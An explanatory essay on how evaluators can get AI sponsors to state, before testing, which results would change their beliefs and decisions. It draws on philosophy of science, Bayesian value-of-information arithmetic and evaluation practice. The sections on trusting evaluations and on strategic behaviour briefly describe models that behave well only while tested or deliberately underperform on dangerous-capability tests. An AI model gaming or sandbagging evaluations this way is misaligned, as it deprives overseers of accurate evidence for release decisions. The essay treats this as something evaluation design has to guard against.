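# Asking "What Would Change Your Mind?" Before Evaluating an AI System

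## What does the question ask, and where does it come from?

Before a test begins, the people planning it can ask everyone with a stake in the outcome, "What would change your mind?" Each person names a result that would make them give up their current view and says what they would then do. The question comes from mid-twentieth-century philosophy of science, where Karl Popper used a version of it to distinguish science from pseudoscience. It also suits AI evaluations, which are organised tests of what a system can do or how it tends to behave. Their results often inform decisions, such as whether to release a model, on which somebody already has a preferred answer.

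Suppose a company has trained a new model, and its head of product hires an outside team to find out whether it is safe to release. The team proposes 120 computer-hacking tasks and asks which score would stop the release. The head of product cannot name one. If the model solved none of the tasks, the company would release it. If it solved 30, the head of product would say that the tasks are artificial because real networks have defenders. If it solved 90, the head of product would say that a rival's model already on sale would do as well, so holding this one back would protect nobody. Neither objection is foolish, but before anyone has run a task, the team cannot think of a score that would stop the release.

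The head of product is the sponsor here: the person or body that commissions an evaluation and decides whether to act on its result. The outside team is the evaluator. The evaluator wants a disconfirmation criterion, meaning a result, stated before the data exist, that would make a named person give up or weaken a stated view. An example is "If the model solves more than 40 of the 120 tasks, I will stop believing that it is safe to release without further safeguards." "We would take a bad score very seriously" does not qualify, because it contains neither a result nor a view. The evaluator can make the same request before a red-team exercise, a test in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. The criterion may then be a kind of failure instead of a score.

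One possible reason a sponsor has no answer is motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether it supports a conclusion one wants, often without noticing. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) drew on a large body of experiments to argue that people who want to believe something still need a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, so they search their memory for facts and rules that would supply one. Someone who wants to believe in their own academic future may recall more successes than failures. They don't notice that their wish affected what they recalled, or that with a different wish they might have built the opposite case. Kunda described people in this state as keeping up an "illusion of objectivity". A head of product under that illusion would sincerely believe their own arguments about the network defenders and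 the rival's model.

Another possibility is disingenuous framing, which means presenting a project as an open question when its sponsor or author will accept only one answer. In that case, the head of product has already decided to release the system and wants a report to show customers.

A sponsor who is deceiving the team and one who is deceiving only themselves look much alike from outside. According to *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), how to tell whether a measured bias comes from motivation or from some other process remains an open problem, even in the laboratory. It is harder still for an evaluator who has a contract to sign and no control group. But the evaluator does not have to diagnose anyone, because both sponsors leave the same blank in the plan, as does one who has never thought about the matter. The team can see the blank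 and ask about it.

### Belief, decision and fair test

The everyday wording of the question mixes three separate questions: what would change your belief, what would change your decision, and what you would accept as a fair test. The head of product's excuses relate to different ones.

Faced with a score of 90, the head of product would point to the rival's model. They would accept that their own model is a capable hacker but release it anyway, because they think the release adds nothing to the danger. That position may be defensible, but it means the evaluation cannot affect the decision, and the evaluator should know this before designing it. A decision can also change when belief hardly does. A board member who thinks the model is very probably safe might delay it over a slightly worrying result, because the harm would be so large if they were wrong.

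Beth Barnes, in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, described a procedure that connects evaluators' beliefs to developers' decisions. Evaluators start from the most plausible path by which a system could cause a catastrophe and ask why they might be wrong to think it safe. Then they work out what properties the model would need for that path to be possible, and what they would see if it had them. The answers become a concrete threshold, and developers can promise to take a specific precaution if a model reaches it. The promise has to come from someone with the authority to keep it.

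The head of product would dismiss the score of 30 as unfair because, in their view, the tasks do not resemble real attacks. People worried about a model can object to a reassuring result in the same way. *When can we trust model evaluations?* makes this kind of argument about tests that only observe a model's behaviour, without further training to draw out what it can do. Trusting such a test requires an independent reason to think the model is not trying to game it, since a model that suspects a test may behave well until the test is over. Someone who holds this view may be right to dismiss a perfect safety score, but they too should say beforehand that they would do so and describe a test they would accept.

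Confusing the three leads to practical problems. If a sponsor says that a score above 40 "would worry me", and the evaluator records that as a promise to stop the release, they will discover the misunderstanding only when the score comes in above 40 and they have to decide whether to release.

### From Popper to Lakatos

Popper came to the subject in Vienna in 1919, while helping the psychologist Alfred Adler in social work with children. He recalled in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957) that he once described to Adler a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained it by the theory, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that with this new case the experience was presumably thousand-and-one-fold.

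Popper objected that the theory could have explained any case. Imagine one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who dies trying to save the child. An Adlerian can say that both suffered from feelings of inferiority, so the first needed to prove that he dared commit a crime and the second that he dared attempt a rescue. A Freudian can say that the first suffered from repression and the second had achieved sublimation. Admirers saw this ability to explain every case as a strength. Popper compared it with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that stars near the sun should appear slightly displaced, an effect visible only during an eclipse. Arthur Eddington's expedition found the displacement in 1919. Nobody would have expected it without Einstein's theory, and if it had definitely been absent, Einstein's theory would have been wrong. Popper concluded that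 a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would contradict it, and called this property falsifiability.

Falsifiability is a property of theories, but in a footnote to the same lecture Popper also asked what people would accept as a refutation. He wrote that investigators have to lay down criteria of refutation beforehand and agree on which observations would count. He then asked what a patient could do that would refute, to the analyst's own satisfaction, psychoanalysis itself and not merely one diagnosis. The distinction matters because an analyst may give up diagnoses every week without ever putting psychoanalysis at risk, just as a developer may fix one reported flaw after another without ever doubting that the model is safe.

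Antony Flew put a similar demand to religious believers in 1950, in *Theology & Falsification*. He began with two explorers who find flowers and weeds growing in a jungle clearing. One believes that a gardener tends the plot, and the other doubts it. They keep watch, electrify a fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but no gardener turns up. The believer decides that the gardener must be invisible, then intangible, then without scent or sound, a process Flew called "death by a thousand qualifications". The sceptic finally asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener at all.

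The question relies on the fact that asserting a statement *p* means denying its negation (*p* ≡ ¬¬*p*). Whatever would make a speaker withdraw *p* is therefore part of what "not *p*" means, and anyone who understands "not *p*" understands *p*. If nothing would count against the claim, the speaker has claimed nothing. So Flew asked the other speakers to name an event, past or future, that they would accept as disproving God's love or God's existence. He thought the question could help either to understand an utterance or to expose it. It does both with the head of product's claim of safety. With a score of 30, "safe" means safe on networks that have defenders. With a score of 90, it means no worse than what a rival sells, which is a different claim, and no number of hacking tasks run on this model alone could settle it.

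The philosopher R. M. Hare replied that religious statements might express a general attitude to the world instead of an assertion. His example, given in Queensborough Community College's notes on the exchange, is our confidence that a car's steering column will not suddenly turn to rubber. Nobody treats this as a hypothesis to test at every bend, and the confidence is still reasonable. Hare's point limits what Flew's question can establish, because a view may be reasonable to live by even if its holder will not expose it to refutation. The point applies poorly to a sponsor who has just paid to have their view tested.

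In *Strong Inference*, the biophysicist John Platt (1964) recommended that scientists also put the question to themselves, as a private habit. In a passage quoted in Idiolect's *But sir, what hypothesis does your experiment disprove?* (2016), he has the scientist ask of any theory what experiment could disprove it, and of any experiment what hypothesis it disproves. The second question is useful to evaluators, who can easily build a test before working out what it is for.

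Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science at the London School of Economics, gave the demand its moral form. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he wrote that intellectual honesty consists in "specifying precisely the conditions under which one is willing to give one's position up". Lakatos was summarizing Popper, though the line can look like his own view when quoted alone. The paper goes on to attack the "naive" form of Popper's philosophy, in which a well-tested refutation obliges scientists to drop a theory.

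One of the objections is that a result contradicts a theory only if other assumptions hold, which affects what counts as a fair test. Suppose a radio telescope gives positions for some distant planets that contradict the best theory of gravity. Astronomers rely on a theory of radio-optics to get those positions, so the observation shows only that the two theories conflict, and the astronomers must choose which to blame. A bad score on the hacking tasks likewise contradicts "the model is safe" only if the tasks resemble real attacks. A disconfirmation criterion is therefore incomplete until the person giving it also says which assumptions they won't question when the result comes in.

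Lakatos's own rule of honesty was milder. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) held that people may honestly stick to a failing research programme and try to rescue it, provided they keep the record public. He thought Popper's question would have stumped some Newtonians as much as some Marxists. Under his rule, a sponsor could honestly release a model despite a bad score, as long as outsiders could see both the score and what the sponsor had said about it beforehand.

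### Ham and Nye, 2014

The best-known public use of the question was in February 2014, when the science broadcaster Bill Nye and the evangelist Ken Ham debated at the Creation Museum in Kentucky. *Bill Nye and Ken Ham Debated Creationism* (Vergano, 2014) reported that they debated whether creationism is scientific. An audience member asked what, if anything, would ever change their minds. Salon's *Bill Nye on creationism* (2014) reported Ham's answer as "I'm a Christian" and interpreted it as "nothing".

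In the transcripts from both Amara and The Singju Post, Ham rules out ever being convinced that the Bible is untrue. He was willing to change models of how Noah's flood happened, but not his belief that it happened. Salon's gloss is therefore accurate about his core belief but omits the models he was open to revising. Popper's analyst, who would give up a diagnosis but never psychoanalysis, takes much the same position. Ham also invited the audience to test the Bible by checking its prophecies and making predictions from it. That invitation would be close to disingenuous, since he had already excluded one of the outcomes, if he had not openly admitted where he started from.

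Nye said that one piece of evidence would change his mind "immediately", such as a fossil that had swum from one rock layer to another, evidence that the universe is not expanding, stars that only appear to be far away, rock layers that form in just 4,000 years, or a way to reset atomic clocks. His answer is far more specific than Ham's, but it is weaker than it sounds. Nye had every reason to expect that none of these things would ever turn up, so he risked little by naming them. He also did not say what he would believe instead. Evidence that the universe is not expanding would upset cosmology but would not change the age of the rocks. It is also hard to believe that he would change his mind immediately, since a geologist who found one stray fossil would first check whether something had disturbed the layers, and should. Ham asked in return about a remark he attributed to Nye, that even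 if Nye came to faith he would never give up believing in billions of years. Nye did not respond to this.

### Why the answer has to come first

Unlike either man, somebody in an evaluation is waiting for a result, so the timing of the answer matters. Before the data exist, nobody knows which criterion will favour them. The head of product and a worried safety researcher may argue over whether the limit should be 40 tasks or 60, but each risks choosing a limit that later works against them. Once the model has scored 50, a limit of 40 stops the release and a limit of 60 permits it, and each side can find respectable reasons for the number it needs. Methodologists call this latitude researcher degrees of freedom, meaning defensible choices in design and analysis that someone can vary until a wanted result appears.

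Some experiments support the point about timing. Kunda reviewed studies by Philip Tetlock in which people who expected to justify their judgments to others showed less bias. In a simulated murder trial, for instance, they gave less undue weight to whatever they had read first. Telling people that they would have to justify their judgments worked only if they were told before they saw the information. Telling them afterwards, but before they gave their judgment, made no difference. Kunda argued that the wish to be accurate affects how people take in information, which they had already done by the time of the later warning. This evidence is indirect, since Tetlock did not ask anyone to say what would change their mind. The wish to be accurate also doesn't always help. In another experiment that Kunda cites, people who expected to justify themselves were more easily swayed by irrelevant details.

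Preregistration is the usual way to fix the order of events. Researchers make a dated, unalterable record of their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect the data. Simply Psychology's *Karl Popper* links the practice to Popper's demand for risky tests. However, a dated record doesn't help if the sponsor has already run similar tests in private and knows roughly what the score will be. GovAI's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes a safeguard for a related problem, in which developers predict how their models will do on an evaluation while an administrator prevents them from running the tests first. An evaluator collecting disconfirmation criteria needs the same safeguard, or at least a list of what the sponsor has already seen.

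The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2020) accepts that stating a prediction first is desirable but denies that this is enough to make a good test. For example, the head of product could publicly and sincerely promise today to cancel the release if the model solves all 120 tasks in under a second. Their criterion would not be fitted to the data, but they would risk nothing because that result is practically impossible.

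## Why does the answer show whether an evaluation can teach anyone anything?

An evaluator can use probability theory to spot promises that risk nothing, like the head of product's. The theory relates what a person believes before a test to what they would believe after each possible result. If someone answers "What would change your mind?" in numbers, the evaluator can check whether the numbers are consistent and whether that person could learn anything from the test.

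Let *H* be a claim, such as "this model is safe to release", and let *E* be a result, such as a pass, meaning that the model solved too few hacking tasks to worry anyone. If it solves more, the test flags it. A person's prior, P(*H*), is the probability they give the claim before seeing the result. Their posterior, P(*H*|*E*), is the probability they give it after seeing *E*. The claim may be true of a model that passes or of one that gets a flag, and the probabilities of those two cases add up to the prior:

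P(*H*) = P(*H*|*E*)P(*E*) + P(*H*|not *E*)P(not *E*)

The prior is therefore an average of the two posteriors, weighted by how likely the person thinks each result is. An average lies between the numbers that go into it, so if a pass would strengthen the belief, a flag must weaken it.

Suppose the head of product is 80% sure that the model is safe and thinks it has a two-in-three chance of passing the evaluation. They say that a pass would make them 95% sure, and that a flag would leave them at 80% because the tasks are artificial. Weighted by the chances of a pass and a flag, those answers average 90%. Anyone who expects to be 90% sure on average after a test should be 90% sure already. To keep both their initial 80% and the 95% after a pass, the head of product has to accept that a flag would lower their confidence to 50%.

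If someone is certain that a system will pass, a flag doesn't have to lower their confidence in it, but a pass can't raise it either. If they are less than certain, the more strongly they expect a pass, the less it can raise their confidence, and the more a flag must lower it for a given rise. For example, if they gave a pass a 98% chance and expected it to raise their confidence by one percentage point, to 81%, a flag would have to lower it to 31%.

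Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the rule with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The court took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but it also took a good life as proof, since witches try to seem virtuous. It treated both fear and calm in prison the same way. Spee could see the trick because he had met many of the accused, whereas someone who followed a single trial would have heard only one of the two opposing arguments. An evaluator who asks beforehand what each result would show can compare both arguments at once.

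A flag and a pass need not change someone's estimate by the same amount, which gives the head of product a partial defence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that can't do the tasks in a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can do them is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer questions about biology and still be no help to a non-expert who wants to build a bioweapon. Suppose the hacking tasks are so easy that the test would flag every dangerous model and nine in ten safe ones. Someone who started with a 20% estimate that the model was dangerous would raise it to only about 22% after a flag, but lower it to zero after a pass. The head of product could honestly call a flag almost meaningless. But they would also have to expect a flag 92% of the time, so a sponsor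 who confidently predicts a pass can't use this defence.

### What a test is worth

A better test makes the effect on decisions easier to see. Say that the company's board gives the model a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that the test flags 90% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. Those two rates are likelihoods, the probabilities of a result if a given claim is true. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. The test would flag 180 of the dangerous ones and 160 of the safe ones, or 340 in all. Bayes' theorem, the rule for turning likelihoods and a prior into a posterior, does the same sum with probabilities:

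P(dangerous | flag) = (0.90 × 0.20) / (0.90 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.18 / 0.34 ≈ 0.53

P(dangerous | pass) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.02 / 0.66 ≈ 0.03

A flag leaves the board with roughly even odds that the model is unsafe, because safe models are so much more common that they account for nearly half of the flags. The probabilities after each result, weighted by how likely that result is, average to the original 0.20 (0.53 × 0.34 + 0.03 × 0.66, allowing for rounding).

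The board then chooses whether to release the model or delay it. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100, in arbitrary units, and releasing a safe one causes none. Delay causes a loss of 10 in either case.

| What the board knows | Chance of this result | Chance of danger | Expected cost of release | Cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 0.20 | 20 | 10 | Delay |
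| Flag | 0.34 | 0.53 | 53 | 10 | Delay |
| Pass | 0.66 | 0.03 | 3 | 10 | Release |

Without the test, the board's best choice is to delay, at a cost of 10. With it, the board delays after a flag and releases after a pass, for an expected cost of 0.34 × 10 + 0.66 × 3.03, or about 5.4. The difference, 4.6, is the test's value of information, meaning how much the board can expect its decision to improve because it will know the result first. The board should pay no more than that for the test. A perfect test would be worth 8.

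The test's entire value to the board, 4.6, comes from passes, because the board would delay without the test and only a pass changes that decision. For a sponsor inclined to release, the result that changes the decision is a flag. The head of product will release the model whatever happens. On the board's figures, the expected loss from that release is 20 with or without the test, so the test is worth nothing to the decision, even if a flag would raise the head of product's own estimate of the danger from 20% to 53%.

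This is an instance of a general theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, and makes it better if there is some chance it will show the original choice to be a mistake. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, credits the first published proof to the philosopher Janina Hosiasson in 1931, although most people cite I. J. Good's 1967 version. According to Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*, the gain from a test with two possible results is zero only if both lead to the same act or the person already knows which result is coming. Researchers have used the same kind of calculation to rank questions. *CruxBench* (2026) scores AI models on how well they propose cruxes, questions whose answers would change a view on a larger dispute, and an earlier forecasting study scored cruxes about AI risk.

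The test improves the board's decisions in expectation, but it can make individual decisions worse. Of the 1,000 models, 20 would be dangerous and pass, so the board would release them because of the test when it would otherwise have delayed them. The test is still worth having because it also lets the board release 640 safe models without a needless delay.

The theorem also assumes that the person will revise their beliefs as probability theory requires and then choose the best option. Skyrms adds that they must know beforehand that they will do both. A head of product under an illusion of objectivity may not meet this last condition, since they could sincerely give sensible numbers today and explain away the flag next month. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that, under the plausible existing decision theories, the theorem does not extend to people whose beliefs are too vague for a single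 number. A board member who can only put the danger "somewhere between 5% and 40%" might therefore reasonably turn down even a free test.

A test can also be useless to someone who is open-minded. With these costs, release is the better choice whenever the chance of danger is below 10%. A board member who starts at 2% would go up to about 8% after a flag and should still release. One who starts at 50% would come down to about 11% after a pass and should still delay. The test is too weak to move either of them across the 10% threshold. If it flagged only 2% of safe models instead of 20%, a flag would move the first board member from 2% to about 48%, and they should then delay. The board members' answers therefore help the evaluator decide what sort of test to build.

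The same logic applies after release. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) modelled a firm that keeps evaluating an AI agent it has already put to work. If the firm cannot repair the agent, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, no amount of evaluation reduces its expected losses from failures, and the firm loses the money it spends on evaluation. They conclude that a firm cannot judge its evaluation budget separately from its repair budget. They derived this result from the model and did not measure it.

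### Would the test have caught the danger?

The argument so far has relied on the test's error rates, most importantly the 90% of dangerous models that it flags. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, focuses on such rates and sets two conditions for data to support a claim. The data must agree with the claim, and the test must have had a high probability of producing a result less favorable to the claim if the claim were false. A pass meets both conditions for "the model is safe", because the test would have flagged nine in ten dangerous models. A flag is weaker support for "the model is dangerous", because the test also flags one in five safe models. Severity therefore depends on the claim as well as the test, so it makes little sense to call a test severe in itself.

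This requirement differs from the calculation with priors because Mayo wants to know how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. In Mayo's *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing* (2022), the head of a drug company gets disappointing trial results and orders the analysts to keep dividing up the data until they find a benefit in some subgroup. The drug may help those patients, but the company has no good evidence that it does, because the search would probably have found a benefit somewhere even if the drug were useless.

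An AI developer could do much the same with the hacking test. Suppose the company runs ten versions, each of which independently misses a dangerous model 10% of the time, and reports only the best result. A dangerous model would pass at least one version about 65% of the time. A reader who didn't know about the other versions would put the chance that the model is dangerous at 3%, when it should be about 14%, which is too high for release by the board's standard.

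Bayesians can do that second calculation too, provided they know how the company chose what to report. Mayo objects to methods that compare only how well two hypotheses fit the data in hand, regardless of the search that produced the data. Such comparisons can also make a claim look well supported just because its rival is weak. One white swan refutes "all swans are black" and fits "90% of swans are white", but it barely tests the 90% figure. Similarly, a model's failure on a single hacking task refutes "this model can break into anything" but does little to show that the model is safe.

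*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) uses Mayo's principle to design a test for algorithms that are supposed to predict one particular thing. The aim is for an algorithm that does not really predict that thing to fail with high probability.

A test's error rates can also change if the model games it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats an evaluation as a game between an evaluator and a system that may be misaligned, meaning it has aims its developers did not intend. In a well-designed evaluation, the system cannot tell testing from real use. Suppose dangerous models can tell the difference and do badly on purpose, so that the test flags only 20% of them instead of 90%, the same rate as for safe models. A pass then leaves the board's estimate at 20%, where it started, and the board learns nothing from the test, however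 open-minded it is.

### From stated beliefs to disingenuous framing

An evaluator can use the sponsor's own answers to challenge the stated purpose of a test. Suppose the head of product says the purpose is to find out whether the model is safe. The evaluator asks how likely they would think it is that the model is dangerous if the test flagged it, and how likely if it passed, and gets the same figure both times. By Bayes' theorem, the head of product must either be certain already or think the test is equally likely to flag a safe model and a dangerous one. Either way, they do not expect to learn anything about safety from this test, which contradicts the purpose they gave.

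A sponsor may instead say that the results would change their beliefs but not their decision. That position is consistent, and people do pay for information they will never act on. Pettigrew sets out a companion theorem, due to Graham Oddie, that gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of a person's beliefs and often raises it. The sponsor is being disingenuous only if they presented the evaluation as a way to decide about the release.

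The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called work of this kind "sham reasoning". In a passage reprinted in the Lyceum Institute's *C.S. Peirce on "Sham Reasoning"* (2024), he described people who check where a method will lead before they agree to use it, so that "it is the conclusion which determines what the reasoning shall be". Haack (1995) calls this pseudo-inquiry, meaning making a case for a conclusion fixed in advance. Peirce added that such people want their reasoning plain and easy, and that if it has to be complicated "they hire a specialist to perform it", which is the role some outside evaluation teams are given.

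The argument shows that the sponsor has misdescribed the project, not that they lied, and they can correct the description in a sentence. It also depends on honest answers, because a sponsor who knows what the evaluator hopes to hear can always invent a second number.

### When the audience is someone else

The head of product might reply that the evaluation was meant for other people. A regulator who starts at 20% and faces the same costs as the board would get the full 4.6 from a test that is worth nothing to the sponsor. Customers might also learn from it, as might the people who choose safeguards for the next model. This is a fair reply, but the evaluator then has to ask those people what would change their minds. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to identify who will use the results, and which decisions depend on them, before building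 anything. Even then, other priorities can override an accurate finding, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out.

An open-minded regulator is still at a disadvantage if the sponsor chooses the test. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow imagine a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who wants to be right and initially believes there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor arranges an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, so it produces incriminating evidence 60% of the time. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, but the evidence still raises their belief in guilt to 50%, just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, though only 30% are guilty. Kamenica and Gentzkow explain that this is possible because Bayes's law fixes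 only the average of the judge's later beliefs.

A sponsor can treat a regulator in the same way. If the regulator weighs errors as the board does, it will allow a release when the chance of danger is no more than 10%. Suppose the sponsor picks a test that never flags a safe model but misses four dangerous ones in nine. A pass then leaves the regulator at exactly 10%, and 89% of models pass, compared with 66% on the original test. The sponsor can release every model that passes, but the regulator's expected loss is still 10, the same as with no test, even though it reasoned correctly. A regulator who agrees to be the audience for a test should therefore have a say in its error rates.

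The public has even less information, because it usually sees only the published report. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared each with *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, under which developers should state what evidence could have significantly changed their conclusions. None of the three reports stated this concretely. Anthropic's gave a threshold for each benchmark but did not explain which combination of scores would have changed the overall conclusion. Three reports from the spring of 2025 are a small and ageing sample, but Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open about these tests, so the omission is probably not limited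 to secretive companies.

If the sponsor says the results will inform a later decision, the evaluator should ask how much later. Zhang and Esposito followed an AI agent that conducts job interviews and found that its reliability shifted even between the updates its developers had logged. After about five weeks, the uncertainty was as large as the biggest change they saw from any update. They call the five-week estimate imprecise, and it comes from one agent at one firm. But a sponsor who pays for a test today to guide a decision next year needs some reason to think the result will still describe the system then.

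## How is the question put before work on an evaluation starts?

Somebody has to collect these numbers, and most sponsors won't have them ready. In *Intended Uses of Findings*, the evaluation specialist Michael Quinn Patton (2008) describes a follow-up study of 20 evaluations of federal health programmes in the United States. Before seeing the findings, none of the people he and his students interviewed had carefully considered how they would use the evaluation. Even so, 78% of the decision makers and 90% of the evaluators said it had affected the programme, though none of the 20 evaluations led directly to a major decision. The study dates from the 1970s and relied on people's own accounts, so the percentages deserve little weight. The lack of forethought is easier to believe, because admitting it didn't make anyone look good.

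### Whom to ask

The evaluator first asks the sponsor to name a person who will answer the question, because the company's position will change only if someone there changes their mind. The model's developers answer next. They may know how earlier versions scored, and they will be the first to call the test unfair if the score is bad. The evaluators should answer too. A team that has spent months building hacking tasks would like to find something with them, and it would also like the company to hire it again. Finally, the evaluator asks somebody known to doubt what the sponsor believes, such as the worried safety researcher in the hacking example. People inside the company can say which bad score would trouble them, but they are poor judges of which good score would fail to persuade an outsider.

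A case Patton worked on shows why the named person matters. In the 1970s the state of Hawaii commissioned an evaluation of a scheme in which three teachers shared two primary classes in one large room. Two teams of evaluators tossed a coin to decide which would argue for keeping the scheme and which for ending it. During the evaluation, an education policymaker told Patton that there was "no question of terminating the program". The evaluation continued anyway, and the state then ended the scheme.

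The evaluation's director said afterwards that the teams had kept to what the "true decision makers" needed to know. Their proposal had named these as the state legislators, the Board of Education and the superintendent. If the evaluators had assumed that one official spoke for the whole state, they would have dropped a question that was still open. Hawaii was also short of money and pupils, so the findings may not have been what ended the scheme.

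Everyone answers separately and in writing. If the head of product announces in a meeting that only a score of 100 would matter, an engineer who had 40 in mind will probably keep quiet. Everyone also has to answer before any pilot, because people who have seen a model solve eight of the first ten tasks can roughly predict the full score.

### What to ask

A single page is enough:

1. What do you now believe about this model, in one sentence, and how sure are you?
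2. Which result would make you less sure, and how sure would you be then?
3. Which result would make you surer, and how sure would you be then?
4. What would you do after each of those results, and what would you do if nobody ran the test?
5. Which objections to the test do you have today?
6. Which results from this test, or one like it, have you already seen?

The first question usually takes the longest. "The model is safe" is too vague to test, because the head of product and the safety researcher can see the same result and still disagree about what "safe" means. A better sentence would be "With its safeguards on, this model will not let a person with no hacking experience break into a small company's network." The evaluator shows both of them the draft and edits it until one agrees with it and the other doubts it. They may find that they agree on this sentence but disagree about what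 happens when somebody steals the model and removes the safeguards. In that case, the 120 tasks need to change before anyone runs them.

In questions 2 and 3, the evaluator asks for a result in each direction to check whether the answers average out to the person's present belief. After question 4, the evaluator should also ask what else will influence the decision. One administrator in Patton's study had hoped for a favourable evaluation of a pilot programme, but the evaluation was unfavourable and the programme ended. The administrator estimated that the evaluation accounted for about a third of that decision. A sponsor who says "a bad score would count for a third, and the launch date for the rest" gives a more useful answer than one who promises to follow the evidence.

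Question 5 makes people raise their objections while the team can still improve the test. If the head of product thinks the tasks are artificial because real networks have defenders, the team can add defenders. The head of product then has to accept the improved tasks or say what is still wrong with them.

### Showing people results that do not exist yet

People answer abstract questions badly, so the evaluator should also show them some invented results. Patton has long recommended this as part of utilization-focused evaluation, which judges an evaluation by whether its intended users use it. In *Utilization-Focused Evaluation (U-FE) Checklist*, Patton (2002) tells evaluators to invent varied, realistic findings before they collect any data and to take the intended users through them. The users then decide explicitly whether the evaluation is worth its likely cost. The 2013 version, as BetterEvaluation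 sets it out, keeps the exercise as step 12 of 17.

For the hacking test, the evaluator could write four one-page reports that differ only in their results, with the model solving 0, 30, 50 or 90 of the 120 tasks. Each report describes the method and includes a short account of a task the model solved or failed. The head of product reads the reports one at a time, in random order, and after each one writes down what they now believe, what they would do, and what is wrong with the test. The other participants do the same in a different order.

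The evaluator then looks for objections that appear under one score but not another. Some of these are fair. "Real networks have defenders" is a reason to doubt a high score but not a low one, because a model that can't break into an undefended network is unlikely to break into a defended one. But "A hundred and twenty tasks are too few to tell us anything" applies equally to every score. If the head of product writes it under 90 but not under zero, the evaluator can show them both pages and ask why.

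*A primer for evaluators* describes the exercise in several development projects in Asia. In one, the evaluator drew up the empty tables for the final report, filled them with hypothetical results and discussed them with the main user, who found more questions that the evaluation needed to cover. A project in Mongolia tried a best case and a worst case, and then added questions about the project's influence on policy and whether its work would last. Another project skipped the exercise to save time, started collecting data and had to go back.

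These accounts come from people who were applying Patton's method, and they have no comparison group. In them, the exercise mostly improved questionnaires. Using it to expose a settled conclusion is a plausible extension of the method, but the primer's cases don't test that use.

The invented pages could leak and be mistaken for real results. Patton describes an experimental school in Saint Paul, Minnesota, whose evaluators wrote a critical report for internal discussion. Newspapers obtained it, and district officials forced changes on the school even though they had promised it five years. A page reporting that a company's unreleased model solved 90 hacking tasks would spread at least as fast, so every copy should be labeled in large type as invented.

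Once the participants have seen the mock results, they revise their written answers, then sign and date them. The head of product's might read:

> I am 80% sure the claim is true. If the model solves more than 50 of the 120 tasks, I will be no more than 50% sure, and I will hold the release until new safeguards bring the score below 50. If it solves 50 or fewer, I will be about 95% sure and will release it. I accept the tasks as revised on Tuesday. I have seen the scores of two earlier versions, 22 and 31.

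### Weak answers and how to follow them up

Few people write anything this clear on their first attempt. First answers tend to fail in one of five ways, and each needs a different reply.

Some people say that no result would change their mind. The test then can't affect their decision, so the evaluator can ask which decision is still open. The head of product may be committed to releasing the model but undecided about whether to offer it to everyone at once or only to vetted customers, and a hacking test could settle that. Patton quotes an account of an education study for the US Congress, led by Paul Hill, that worked this way. Positions in some of the debates had long been fixed, so Hill looked for findings on issues where the parties could still negotiate. The study led to many specific changes in federal law.

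If nothing is still undecided, the evaluator should ask what the report is for. Patton lists "legitimative use", in which people use findings to justify a decision they made before the evaluation began. He also advises evaluators to check whether the sponsor has provided a reasonable budget and enough time, rather than take praise for evidence at face value.

Others name a result that will never happen, like the head of product's 120 tasks in under a second. The evaluator can then ask about less extreme results, such as 120 tasks in a day or 100 in a week, until one is no longer enough to change the sponsor's mind. It also helps to ask the safety researcher how likely the named result is. The researcher's estimate is more informative than the sponsor's, because even an honest sponsor who is 99% sure that a model is safe will think any alarming result improbable. If even the researcher gives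 the result no chance, the sponsor can name it without any risk of having to change their mind.

A third group will count evidence in one direction only. Advice about influencing policy can encourage this. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk about work at the think tank RAND, Wei suggests asking whether demonstrating a capability would move policymakers to pay attention and act. That is a sensible way to choose between two tests, but it leaves open what policymakers should do if the model lacks the capability. A one-sided answer from the safety researcher might be "A high score would prove the model dangerous, and a low one would prove nothing." The evaluator should ask why a low score would prove nothing. If the researcher replies that the team might not have tried hard enough to get the model's best performance, the team can agree in advance on a minimum effort, after which a low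 score must count as some evidence that the model is not dangerous.

Some criteria are so vague that almost any result could be said to meet them. The Swedish aid-evaluation body EBA (2021) found a similar problem in its own field, where evaluators routinely ask whether a project is "relevant" and almost always find that it is. Evaluators can learn very little from a verdict that hardly varies. "Serious hacking ability" has the same defect. To test a criterion, the evaluator can give it and the four mock reports to two colleagues who have not discussed it, and ask each which reports meet it. If they disagree, the criterion needs rewriting.

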